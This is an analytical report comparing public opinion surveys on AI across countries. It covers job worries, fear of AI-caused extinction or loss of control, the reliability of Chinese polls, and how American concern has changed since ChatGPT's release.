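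Part of this optimism may come from Ipsos' online panels, whose members in poorer countries may benefit most from AI tools and be more confident using them. However, better-educated people in Pew's middle-income countries were more likely to expect job losses, so the panels may not make every answer more optimistic.

The hopeful and worried answers are also about different things. In the survey that the Express Tribune reported, Southeast Asia had a net score of +27 for concern about job losses, the highest of any region. An Indonesian who thinks AI will bring more good than harm, but worries that it will take her call centre job, would count as optimistic in the Ipsos survey and worried in the other, so a single label such as "optimistic" would leave out her concern about jobs.

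### Which rankings hold up

The table gives two results for each of 11 countries. The first is, where possible, the share of people who were more concerned than excited, and the second comes from another survey or a different question. Gallup's percentages are based only on people who had heard of AI.

| Country | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, 2026) | 74% worried, the highest of 37 countries (Gallup, 2026) |
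| Canada | One of the two most negative of 15 publics (GZERO Media, 2026) | Among the four most worried of 37 publics (Gallup, 2026) |
| Australia | 49% more concerned than excited (New Space Economy, 2025 data) | 76% expect fewer jobs (TechSpot, 2026) |
| Greece | 47% more concerned than excited (New Space Economy, 2025 data) | Near the top of 29 countries for worry about jobs (Bautista and colleagues, 2022–26 data) |
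| Italy | 50% more concerned than excited (New Space Economy, 2025 data) | At most 38% of 18-to-29-year-olds worried about their careers (YouGov) |
| Netherlands | 34% more concerned than excited (Pew, 2025) | 67% worried, among the highest of 37 countries (Gallup, 2026) |
| Brazil | 48% more concerned than excited (New Space Economy, 2025 data) | Among the most positive of 15 publics (GZERO Media, 2026) |
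| India | 19% more concerned than excited (Axios, 2025) | Net score of +40 for concern about job losses (The Express Tribune) |
| South Korea | 16% more concerned than excited (Axios, 2025) | 76% expect fewer jobs (TechSpot, 2026) |
| Nigeria | Among the most positive of 15 publics (GZERO Media, 2026) | 26% expect fewer jobs, 27% more (TechSpot, 2026) |
| Philippines | 82% worried about jobs (Bautista and colleagues, 2022–26 data) | More people unsure about job losses than expecting them (TechSpot, 2026) |

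The most secure finding is that the United States ranks among the most worried countries. This result appears in telephone, face-to-face and online surveys, whether or not the question forces a choice between feelings. Canada and Australia also rank high in every survey that covers them, and YouGov's comparison supports the idea that English-speaking countries are gloomier about AI than Western European ones. Greece is near the top on two quite different questions.

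The evidence that people in the Nordic countries worry little about jobs is nearly as strong. Finland is at the bottom of the ISSP ranking. Sweden, Norway and Denmark are near the bottom in the Tribune's survey, and Denmark is in YouGov's less worried group. These results are all about work, so we can't infer from them that Nordic people worry little about AI in general.

People surveyed in India and Nigeria are comparatively positive about AI overall. Those in India also worry a lot about jobs, and this combination appears in enough surveys to be real. It may be common in other fast-growing economies too.

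Brazil's position is the least certain. Pew found it among the most concerned countries in 2025, but Public First, the London company whose results GZERO Media reported, found it among the most positive in June 2026. Public First polls mainly online, so it may have missed many poorer Brazilians. Opinion may also have changed in a year. The two polls differ in their questions, samples and dates, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

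The Dutch results are easier to reconcile. The Netherlands was in the middle of Pew's 2025 list but is near the top of Gallup's, probably in part because Gallup's first 37 countries include few other wealthy Western ones. The Netherlands may drop down Gallup's list as results arrive from more of Europe.

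## Which countries fear that AI could escape control or end humanity?

Most of the usable figures on fear of an AI catastrophe come from rich Western countries. In September 2026, about six in ten adults in both the United States and France saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The share was clearly lower in Germany and Spain. No recent figures were found for India, Indonesia, Brazil or Nigeria.

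### Loss of control in the 15-country survey

The widest recent survey to touch on loss of control is Public First's from June 2026. The company questioned more than 18,000 people, an average of about 1,200 per country, in eight advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, Britain and the United States) and seven emerging ones (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam).

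GZERO Media reported that slightly more than a third of respondents named AI development among their biggest worries for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. At about the same time, only 6% of American voters in The Argument's poll picked AI as one of their top two issues. The polls differ in both the countries they covered and the questions they asked. An American voter might think of AI when asked about worries for the next five years, but grocery prices when asked about political issues.

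"AI development" could also cover almost any harm. The most common fears included job losses, misuse by bad actors and loss of human control over advanced AI systems, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Published accounts of the survey give no percentage for loss of control, overall or for any single country. The phrase "takes control" is also vague, since it could describe a system that resists being switched off or a bank that lets software decide who gets a mortgage.

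Americans in the same survey worried most about misinformation, deepfakes and job loss, not loss of control, according to Dahlkamp's *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026) in Politico. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) similarly found that misinformation, jobs and privacy worried more people than threats to the economy or to human civilisation. If loss of control was still among the most common fears across the 15 countries, it either ranked just behind the top concerns in the United States or was more prominent elsewhere, and only a country-by-country table could show which.

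The survey's gap between richer and poorer countries comes from a different question, whether AI would make society better or worse. The United States and Canada had the highest net share of negative answers, followed by France, Britain and Germany. In the United States, 31% expected AI to make society better and 40% expected it to make society worse. Nigeria had the highest net share of positive answers, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

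Wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern. Singapore is one of the richest countries in the survey, but Dahlkamp reported a widespread and persistent belief there that AI will benefit society. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* contrasted a gloomier West with more optimistic Asian and emerging markets, which fits Singapore better.

None of this shows that Nigerians are less afraid than Americans of losing control to AI. A Nigerian who expects AI to create opportunities might also expect it to become dangerous one day, and could give the same answer to Public First's question about society as someone who sees no danger.

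### AI among the possible causes of extinction

In August 2025, YouGov asked people in nine Western countries to choose the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. In each country, between 9% and 16% put robots or AI among their top three. Nuclear war was the most common choice in every country, at between 53% and 65%.

The English-speaking countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) were the most negative about AI in general. There, 31% to 36% thought AI's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits, compared with 14% to 27% in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Spaniards were the most positive, with 37% describing their attitude to AI as positive and 21% as negative.

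The nine countries differed less on extinction than on AI's overall effect, even after accounting for the smaller room that small percentages have to vary. One way to account for this is to compare odds, meaning the number of people who gave an answer for each person who did not. On drawbacks, the odds were about 3.5 times as high in the most negative country (36%) as in the least negative (14%). On extinction, where the percentages ranged from 9% to 16%, the highest odds were only 1.9 times the lowest.

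Chance probably doesn't explain all the variation between countries in how readily people think of AI as a cause of extinction. If YouGov surveyed 1,000 people in each country and exactly 12% of every public would choose AI, the nine results would typically span about three points, but the actual results span seven. Any real differences are modest, though. YouGov pointed out the gap between English-speaking and Western European countries on benefits, jobs and careers, but not on extinction, which weakly suggests that the gap on extinction was smaller or absent.

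As in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, a low rank does not show that people consider AI safe. The survey is also more than a year old, and public debate about AI and extinction became much louder in September 2026.

### The United States in September 2026

That month's argument began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, published a post about his resignation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an "online panic" as millions of people discovered that leading researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Within days, American pollsters were asking about extinction, so their results come from a few weeks of unusual alarm.

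In an online poll for Politico between 13 and 15 September, Public First asked 2,064 American adults how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The stated margin of error was 2.2 points. The Express Tribune reported the shares for the three highest answers, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported the combined share for the lowest ones.

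| Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Share of American adults |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Significant | 20% |
| Moderate | 26% |
| Very small or none | 22% |
| Remainder | 15% |

The headline figure of "about two-thirds" is the sum of the top three rows, 63%. The top two rows sum to 37%, so a newspaper could also have reported that most Americans do not see a significant risk. Among the 85% who chose one of the listed answers, the median answer was "moderate". The poll asked people to judge the size of a risk, not how they felt about it, so it does not support Landymore's headline that a majority is terrified.

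"Almost certain" is ambiguous too. Some of the 17% may think that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, and others that it almost certainly could. The group split evenly between 2024 voters for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, although 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Sincere belief unrelated to party would produce an even split, but so would respondents choosing an extreme answer without much thought, a known problem with online panels.

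Quinnipiac University's poll, released on 30 September, is a useful check because the university recruits its respondents at random. It asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The words "could potentially threaten" set a low bar, which helps to explain why the total concerned, 73%, is higher than Politico's 63%. The strongest answers in the two polls are similar, with 38% very concerned in Quinnipiac's and 37% seeing at least a significant risk in Politico's.

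The Argument's poll from around the start of June is consistent with these results, although it came before the September debate. In that poll, 27% of voters called extinction through AI likely, which falls between the 17% who later said "almost certain" and the 37% who saw at least a significant risk. The total depends a good deal on the wording, but all three polls suggest that between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans consider the danger serious.

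Liberals are more concerned than conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, also from September, reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives are concerned. That 17-point gap is wider than the 10-point gap between Harris and Trump voters in the Politico poll, perhaps because people who call themselves liberal or conservative hold firmer views than the average voter for either candidate.

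### Survival and misuse are not the same worry

Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Another 2% said without prompting that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

The two results together show that people who fear for human survival often worry more about human misuse of AI than about losing control of it. Since 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival and 52% were more concerned about misuse than about autonomous agents, at least 25% must have been both. Even if everyone who chose AI agents was also concerned about human survival, they would make up less than half of the 73%.

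Someone who fears only misuse could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that AI threatens human survival. The difference between misuse and loss of control matters for policy, because limiting who can use a dangerous model would help against terrorists but would do little to stop a system from escaping its developers.

Respondents had to choose which danger concerned them more, so the results don't show how many of the 52% also fear autonomous agents, or how much.

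### Does general concern predict fear of extinction?

The best comparison between countries comes from the French results of Public First's polling in six Western countries for Politico. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (Loupia, 2026) reported that 62.3% of French adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely than the French to see such a risk.

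Four countries can therefore be placed on both scales, at least roughly.

| Country | Attitude to AI in general | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (Politico, September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | One of the two most negative of 15 publics (GZERO Media, 2026) | 63% |
| France | Next most negative after the United States and Canada (GZERO Media, 2026) | 62.3% |
| Germany | Negative, but less so than France and Britain (GZERO Media, 2026) | Clearly lower than France |
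| Spain | Warmest of nine publics (YouGov, 2025) | Clearly lower than France |

Of the four countries, the two whose publics are more negative about AI are also the two more inclined to see a risk of extinction. But with only four countries, this overlap would occur one time in six even if general attitudes had no connection with fear of extinction.

The sizes of the gaps between countries are less consistent. A survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries by the polling firm Mandate, described in Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, found that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. On extinction, though, the French and American figures are less than a point apart, so French people seem about as ready as Americans to believe that AI could destroy humanity, even though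 they complain less about its current effects.

In Pew's 2025 survey, Americans were far more likely than the Dutch to be mainly concerned about AI. But when an older Existential Risk Observatory survey asked people to name extinction threats without giving them a list, about 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI, compared with about 7% of Americans. This suggests that a country with more general concern about AI can have less fear of extinction from it. The four-point gap could be partly due to chance, but it gives no sign that Americans fear extinction from AI more than the Dutch do.

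People within a single country can also have one kind of concern without the other. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI's threat to human survival, while 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. So at least a fifth of Americans worry that AI threatens human survival without expecting it to do them more harm than good from day to day. They may find a chatbot helpful at work and still think its successors could be extremely dangerous.

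General concern about AI thus indicates fairly well which of these few Western publics fear extinction most, but it is a poor measure of how much they fear it. It is unknown whether general concern is any guide outside the West. The best tests would be countries with extreme levels of general concern, such as South Korea and India, where only 16% and 19% were mainly concerned in 2025, or Brazil, where 48% were. If South Koreans turned out to be as worried about extinction as the French, general concern would be almost useless for estimating fear of extinction.

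### Asia, Africa and Latin America

A search found no percentages from 2025 or 2026 surveys on extinction or loss of control for any country in Africa, Latin America or Asia outside China. Some may exist in national polls that the international press did not cover. Public First almost certainly has relevant answers for nine of these countries (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Singapore, South Africa and Vietnam), because loss of control was one of the fears its respondents named. Publishing those answers by country would fill much of the gap.

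The large surveys that reach these regions mostly measure other things. Gallup's survey covers awareness of AI, frequency of use, emotional response, expected impact and trust, according to Gault. When Gallup finishes its interviews in about 140 countries, researchers will be able to compare worry about AI in Malta and Malawi, but "worried" will cover everything from exam cheating to human extinction. Gallup's senior scientist has already said that New Zealand, Ireland and Malta rank near the top for worry, along with larger Western countries, but no recent figure on fear of extinction has turned up for any of the three.

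Ipsos has the same limitation. According to the Stanford HAI report, 52% of people across 30 countries said in 2025 that AI products make them nervous, but most AI products people know are chatbots and phone features, not the systems researchers warn about. Pew's international questions on jobs, inequality and the balance between concern and excitement do not mention catastrophe either.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, has surveyed more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds of its Global Dialogues, using an AI system to collect their reasons as well as their answers. Its summary of the first year, *How the World Lives with AI*, reports no results on extinction or AI escaping control. It does report that 37% thought AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives, and that 58% trusted chatbots more than elected representatives.

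Those answers suggest that many people might see a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over decisions to AI one at a time, as an improvement, at least where they think little of their politicians. Someone who would welcome an AI system in place of a corrupt minister is unlikely to describe the change as AI "taking control", so a survey with questions only about fear would miss this view. The question was about the quality of decisions, so the answers do not show that people would accept a transfer of power they could not reverse.

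Asking about extinction in more countries would raise problems that pollsters in the West can mostly ignore. Few adults in Malawi have heard of AI, so many respondents would first hear of it from a question about whether it could end humanity. Their answers would probably depend heavily on how the interviewer described it. A pollster could ask only people who had heard of AI, as Gallup does, but the results would describe a small minority who are probably younger, richer and more urban than the population as a whole.

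Repeated polls are even scarcer. YouGov has asked Americans about AI ending the human race several times since 2023, but there seems to be no comparable series covering many countries. The six-country Politico poll was taken only once, in the month when the extinction debate reached the front pages. If France's 62.3% was a reaction to that news, a second poll might find a much lower figure, and France might no longer appear tied with the United States.

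## What do people in China think, and can the surveys be trusted?

In almost every international survey that includes China, its people are among the most optimistic about AI. The surveys support this finding at least for people in cities and online, but they also show that optimism about AI does not generally come with opposition to strict rules. There is too little evidence, and it is too old, to tell whether people in China fear a catastrophe.

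China and the United States are the two leading developers of frontier AI, yet many surveys leave China out. Neither Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries nor Public First's June 2026 survey of 15 countries included it. Ipsos collects Chinese data, but Stanford HAI notes that the company supplied the 2025 figures directly and may not publish them in its own reports.

### How optimistic are they?

*China's Last Bus*, a May 2026 essay in Asterisk, cites Stanford HAI's 2026 report, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, cites a survey that put the Chinese figure at 69%, still far above the American one.

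In a 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 89% of Chinese respondents expected AI to bring a range of benefits, and 67% were concerned about negative outcomes (*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, 2025). In the same survey, 10% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so at least 57% were concerned but did not hold that view.

GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment*, published in May 2026, found that 13% of Gen Z respondents (born from the late 1990s onwards) in China considered "the dangers of artificial intelligence" a "very serious" global problem, compared with 40% in the United States. The polling firm had surveyed 31,960 people of all ages online in 33 markets in July and August 2025. If a quarter of each country's sample belonged to Gen Z, about 240 young people answered in each country. The margin of error on the 27-point gap would then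 be about eight points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The gap is hard to interpret. Young Italians also scored 13% in GlobeScan's survey and young Indians 40%, yet in Pew's 2025 survey of all adults, 50% of Italians and only 19% of Indians were mainly concerned about AI. So a low GlobeScan score does not necessarily mean the public is unconcerned. GlobeScan's published comparison also leaves out people who called the dangers "somewhat serious", who may be numerous in China.

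Young Chinese people may also be calmer for reasons that have little to do with AI. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, traced the difference first to the two countries' economic outlooks and job prospects. In October, Wong (2026), in *AI Fears Rise in China Over Robots and Job Security*, reported that anxiety about automation was overtaking environmental worries in Chinese public opinion. If that is right, figures from 2025 may overstate how calm people are, at least about jobs.

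### Enthusiasm, or fear of missing the bus?

The essay in Asterisk argues that the usual survey questions cannot distinguish enthusiasm for AI from fear of being left behind by it. In the 1990s, China's state-owned companies laid off more than 24 million workers, and many people concluded that anyone who failed to adapt would get no help. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which every new opportunity seems like the last. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, which the essay attributes to terror of becoming obsolete overnight.

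Someone with this attitude could truthfully tell a pollster that AI is beneficial, as learning English is, and still dread it. The essay cites a survey in which 95% of Chinese respondents were willing to accept AI, while 49% believed it would replace jobs.

The "last bus" theory is plausible but untested, since people who simply like AI and expect some job losses would give the same answers. S&P Global found that fear of losing a job to AI was less intense in China than in India, which doesn't particularly support the theory. A better test would be to ask people whether they would use AI if nobody else did.

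### Who answers the surveys?

Most of these results come from people who are online. KPMG describes its panels as representative, but it collected the answers over the internet, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. At least 64% of the Chinese respondents said they had some training in AI or a related field. *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), KPMG's press release, reports that 93% of Chinese employees used AI at work, compared with 58% worldwide. These high shares suggest that the sample leans towards educated city dwellers, as online panels usually do.

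A large household survey avoids this problem. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) analysed in-person interviews with a probability sample of 10,294 adults across 31 provinces, conducted in 2024 and 2025. People who were generally more inclined to trust automated technology saw more benefits in AI, but also more risks. In some contexts, people who saw more risk were more willing to use AI.

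Ding and colleagues suggest that people may feel protected where the government regulates AI and they trust the authorities, so they can accept AI even when they see a danger in it. They asked about 11 applications, such as medical robots and driverless cars, but not about catastrophe. Still, the finding suggests that Chinese acceptance of AI is not proof that people see no danger in it.

### Extinction and loss of control

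The most detailed evidence on Chinese views of extinction risk from AI comes from students. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the country's two most prestigious, between 18 and 20 April 2024. They recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan. They based several questions on American polls from the previous year, so the results can be roughly compared.

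| Subject | Chinese students, April 2024 | American adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a threat to the human race | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed | YouGov: 44% called extinction through AI likely |
| AI becoming more intelligent than people | 50% agreed | Rethink Priorities: 67% thought it at least moderately likely |
| AI's effects on their own lives | 31% worried, 49% worried little or not at all | Rethink Priorities: 72% worried little or not at all |
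| Six-month pause on large AI systems | 35% in favour, 43% against | YouGov: about 60% in favour |
| Government regulation of AI | 85% in favour, 6% against | Rethink Priorities: 70% in favour, 21% against |

The students were less than half as likely as Americans to see AI as a threat to humanity. But they were, if anything, slightly more worried about their own lives, since at most 28% of the Americans worried more than a little. Eighty per cent of the students still expected AI to do more good than harm.

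When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics, much as in Rethink Priorities' American poll. But when they ranked the risks of AI alone, more students put existential risk first than any other risk except surveillance and loss of privacy. So although few students expected AI to endanger humanity, many considered this one of the worst things it could do.

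These are elite students, so their answers cannot represent China's 1.4 billion people. The answers are also more than two and a half years old, and AI has become far more capable since.

A March 2024 poll by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, gives a very different impression, with 63% of respondents agreeing that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, notes that more than two-thirds of the sample were under 35 and that it was unclear what "loss of control" meant. The word "might" also makes the statement easy to agree with, and a person can fear loss of control without fearing extinction, so this poll and the students' answers need not conflict.

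*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), a comparison of Germany and China, asked Chinese participants how risky various developments would be. On a scale from −100% to 100%, AI surpassing human intelligence scored 40%. Misuse by criminals scored 100%, meaning every respondent chose the highest answer. That unanimity suggests very few people rated each statement, so the study is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

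After reviewing the polls available in May 2024, Concordia AI tentatively concluded that the Chinese public seemed to think advanced AI could cause human extinction, but that people could control the risk. It warned that none of the polls was fully representative, and that those on the most advanced AI were not representative at all. Its conclusion would fit Ding and colleagues' idea that people feel protected, but neither source shows that most Chinese people think this.

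### Rules, but not a pause

The students wanted regulation far more than they wanted a pause. At least 28% of them favoured government regulation and opposed pausing. The Center for Long-Term AI, another Beijing research organisation, found a similar contrast in a poll described by Corvino and Li. In that poll, 27.4% of Chinese respondents supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. In answer to another question, 90.8% said every large model used in social services should have to follow an ethics, safety and governance framework.

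In the KPMG survey, 63% of Chinese respondents said that AI needs regulation, compared with 70% worldwide. But 69% of the Chinese respondents thought that current safeguards were sufficient, so some may have seen no need for more rules. Support was higher when the question named a specific harm, with 86% wanting laws and other action against AI-generated misinformation.

The students supported cooperation with other countries as well as rules at home. While 26% thought that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, 61% disagreed.

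### Which answers are politically safe?

People in an authoritarian state may give the answers they think the authorities want. Corvino and Li warn that although the answers to their survey were anonymous, respondents had to submit WeChat IDs to receive payment. The two most political questions, on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, drew strong support for positions that the government also holds.

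The students seem not to have been very guarded. They ranked surveillance as the top AI risk, an awkward answer in a country with extensive state surveillance. In an online discussion, Corvino recalled that respondents had been casual and mostly amused, but added that this was "just vibes". In-person interviews like those that Ding and colleagues used reach people who are offline, but some people may be more careful with a stranger in their home.

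Media coverage could change what people believe as well as what they will say. A March 2026 New York Times article, quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026), reported that censors had removed posts about self-driving car crashes and that state media had compared taxi drivers' worries about their jobs to the Luddite movement. Someone who never sees reports of the crashes may be sincerely optimistic. Xinhua suggested that the optimism might come from practical benefits, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change.

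But the state does not suppress every warning about AI. The same Times article reported that Xi Jinping, China's leader, had said AI must not "spiral out of control". In late 2023, the computer scientist Gao Wen mentioned the possible "extinction of humanity" in articles for Communist Party newspapers, according to Concordia AI. Critical writing was also common on WeChat a few years ago. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, a 2021 study of opinion pieces, found that 27.1% of WeChat articles stressed risks and 37.7% weighed risks against opportunities. At most about 7% were mainly positive, although people who write about ethics probably worry more than most.

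Caution could therefore affect answers to each question differently. Praising AI and supporting government regulation are politically safe answers. Supporting a pause is less safe, because it goes against the national strategy of developing AI rapidly. It is hard to say which answer a cautious person would choose on extinction.

### How a list experiment finds hidden opinions

Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hide an opinion. They randomly split respondents into two groups and show the first group a few harmless statements, for example four. The second group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "China should slow down AI development". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.1, the difference of 0.3 means about 30% agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers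 then compare this with the share who agree when asked directly.

This method is less precise than asking directly. With 1,000 people in each group and typical variation in the counts, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, compared with about two for a direct question to all 2,000. The method also fails to protect someone who agrees with all five statements, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people would agree with in full.

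No published list experiment seems to have covered Chinese opinions on AI, but several have covered support for the government. In 2019, the political scientists Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg reported that direct questions in an online survey overstated support by about 25 percentage points. Concealment was more common among young, urban and wealthy respondents, the kind of people who dominate most AI surveys. In 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that support for the Communist Party was over 90% in direct questions but between 50% and 70% in list experiments.

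Attitudes to AI are surely less sensitive than attitudes to the Party, so 25 points is probably close to a worst case. An error that large would cut the share of students expecting more good than harm from 80% to 55%, and support for regulation from 85% to 60%. Even if all 25 points came from hidden opponents of regulation, opposition would rise only from 6% to 31%. The result for a pause is much less robust. If 25% of the students secretly wanted one, true support would be 60%, about the same as YouGov found among Americans.

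## How has concern changed since ChatGPT, and which events moved it?

Americans' general concern about AI jumped once, between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and about half of adults have been mainly concerned ever since. Fear that AI will end the human race instead fell during 2023 and 2024, then rose again in the first half of 2025. Well-known events happened near some of these turning points, but the polls are usually too far apart to tie a change to any one event.

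Only a question repeated by the same pollster can show change, because new wording can move answers more than a year of news does. Few such questions exist. In Ready Research's collection, no group of questions about extinction or catastrophe covers more than three dates, and the best-covered subject, general sentiment, covers six. Our World in Data tracks American trends mainly through two YouGov surveys, one asking workers whether they fear automation and the other asking the public whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence.

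### How large a change has to be

If a pollster asks 1,000 people a question in March and another 1,000 in September, and about half say yes each time, each result has a margin of error of 3.1 points. The margin on the change between them is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000 + 0.25 / 1,000), or 4.4 points. This is less than 3.1 plus 3.1 because the two errors sometimes cancel out. A rise from 48% to 51% is therefore not good evidence that public opinion changed.

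When only about 10% of people choose an answer, two polls of 1,000 can detect a change of about 2.6 points, which is smaller than the change they can detect for more common answers.

Weighting raises the threshold. It increased the variance by a factor of 1.67 in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), which takes the threshold from 4.4 points to 5.7 (4.4 × √1.67). YouGov's stated margin of about 4 points for a poll of 1,112 people leads to the same figure. A change of less than about six points between ordinary polls of about 1,000 people is therefore doubtful unless later polls confirm it.

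A change below the threshold can still be real. If concern rose by three points, two simple random polls of 1,000 people each would miss it about three times in four. Small polls can therefore rule out a large shift after an event, but they cannot show that the event had no effect.

### What the American series show

The table sets three repeated questions beside the events that came between polls. YouGov's percentages combine "very" and "somewhat" for both of its questions.

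| Poll date | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov: AI will affect society negatively | Events since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | – | – | – |
| December 2022 | 38% | – | – | ChatGPT's release |
| April 2023 | – | 46% | – | Open letter calling for a pause |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | – | – | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google; CAIS statement |
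| November 2023 | – | 43% | – | – |
| August 2024 | 51% | – | – | – |
| November–December 2024 | – | 36% | 34% | – |
| March 2025 | – | 37% | 40% | DeepSeek's new model |
| June 2025 | 50% | 43% | 47% | – |
| March–April 2026 | – | – | 46% | – |
| June 2026 | 52% | – | – | – |

In Pew Research Center (2026)'s series, the share who were mainly concerned rose 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, far too much to be chance. Most of the rise came from a fall in the share who were equally concerned and excited, from 46% to 36%. The share who were mainly excited fell from 15% to 10%. Since that summer the concerned share has stayed between 50% and 52%.

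The national figure stayed flat, but two age groups moved in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of under-30s who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. Even if only 400 people in each group answered each poll, the margin of error on a change would be about seven points before weighting, so both shifts are probably real.

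The figure for young adults rose by eight points a year, from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, which suggests a gradual cause rather than a reaction to one event. Expected job losses are an obvious candidate. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, the largest rise of any age group.

Gallup (2026) found a similar age pattern in trust. The share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly rose gradually for two years, then fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. It fell especially sharply among 18-to-29-year-olds. The overall drop is small enough to be due to chance.

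Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country's jobs, but workers' concern about their own jobs has barely changed. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The share of workers concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to AI stayed between 34% and 36% in four YouGov surveys from July 2023 to spring 2026.

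### ChatGPT and the warnings of spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Pew began interviewing Americans 12 days later. Concern was only one percentage point higher than 13 months before. The release therefore caused no immediate alarm that Pew could detect, though many Americans had probably not yet heard of the chatbot.

The jump came during the seven and a half months between that poll and Pew's next one, when ChatGPT became a household name and OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and began speaking publicly about AI's dangers, and the Center for AI Safety published the CAIS statement. Pew's two polls can't show how much each event contributed to the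 14-point rise.

YouGov's question about extinction allows a closer test, because it was first asked on 3 April 2023, after the open letter but before Hinton's departure and the CAIS statement. In April, 46% were concerned, and by 20 November 43% were, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you* (2023). The three-point fall is near the limit of what chance could produce, but the share who were not at all concerned rose from 17% to 23%, which is harder to explain that way.

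By that autumn, fear of extinction had not visibly increased after two of the best-known warnings about it. The warnings may have caused a spike in June that faded before YouGov asked again. The open letter's effect can't be tested this way because YouGov had no earlier figure to compare with the 46%.

Fear of extinction kept falling, to 36% in late 2024, ten points below its April 2023 level, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* Pew's measure of general concern barely changed over the same period, so many Americans stayed uneasy about AI in daily life while worrying less about extinction. Learning about AI probably did not reassure people, because 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about it were concerned about extinction.

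### DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones, and American technology shares fell sharply. In YouGov polls, concern about extinction was 36% shortly before this and 37% in March, so DeepSeek seems to have had no effect on it. The share expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% to 40%, which is about the smallest change that two such polls can reliably detect.

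DeepSeek is a weak explanation even for that rise. Donald Trump returned to the White House in the same month, with the heads of several technology companies at his inauguration, and some Americans may have judged AI by its association with them. The increase also continued after DeepSeek left the headlines. YouGov (2025) put the negative share at 41% in April and 47% in June, and fear of extinction rose from 37% to 43% between March and June.

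That second rise has no obvious trigger among the events usually listed. The shares of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, the loss of human creativity and the decline of face-to-face contact each rose by about five points too. The same people answered all the questions, though, so these increases are not independent evidence of growing concern. If the June sample happened to include somewhat gloomier people, every figure would have risen together.

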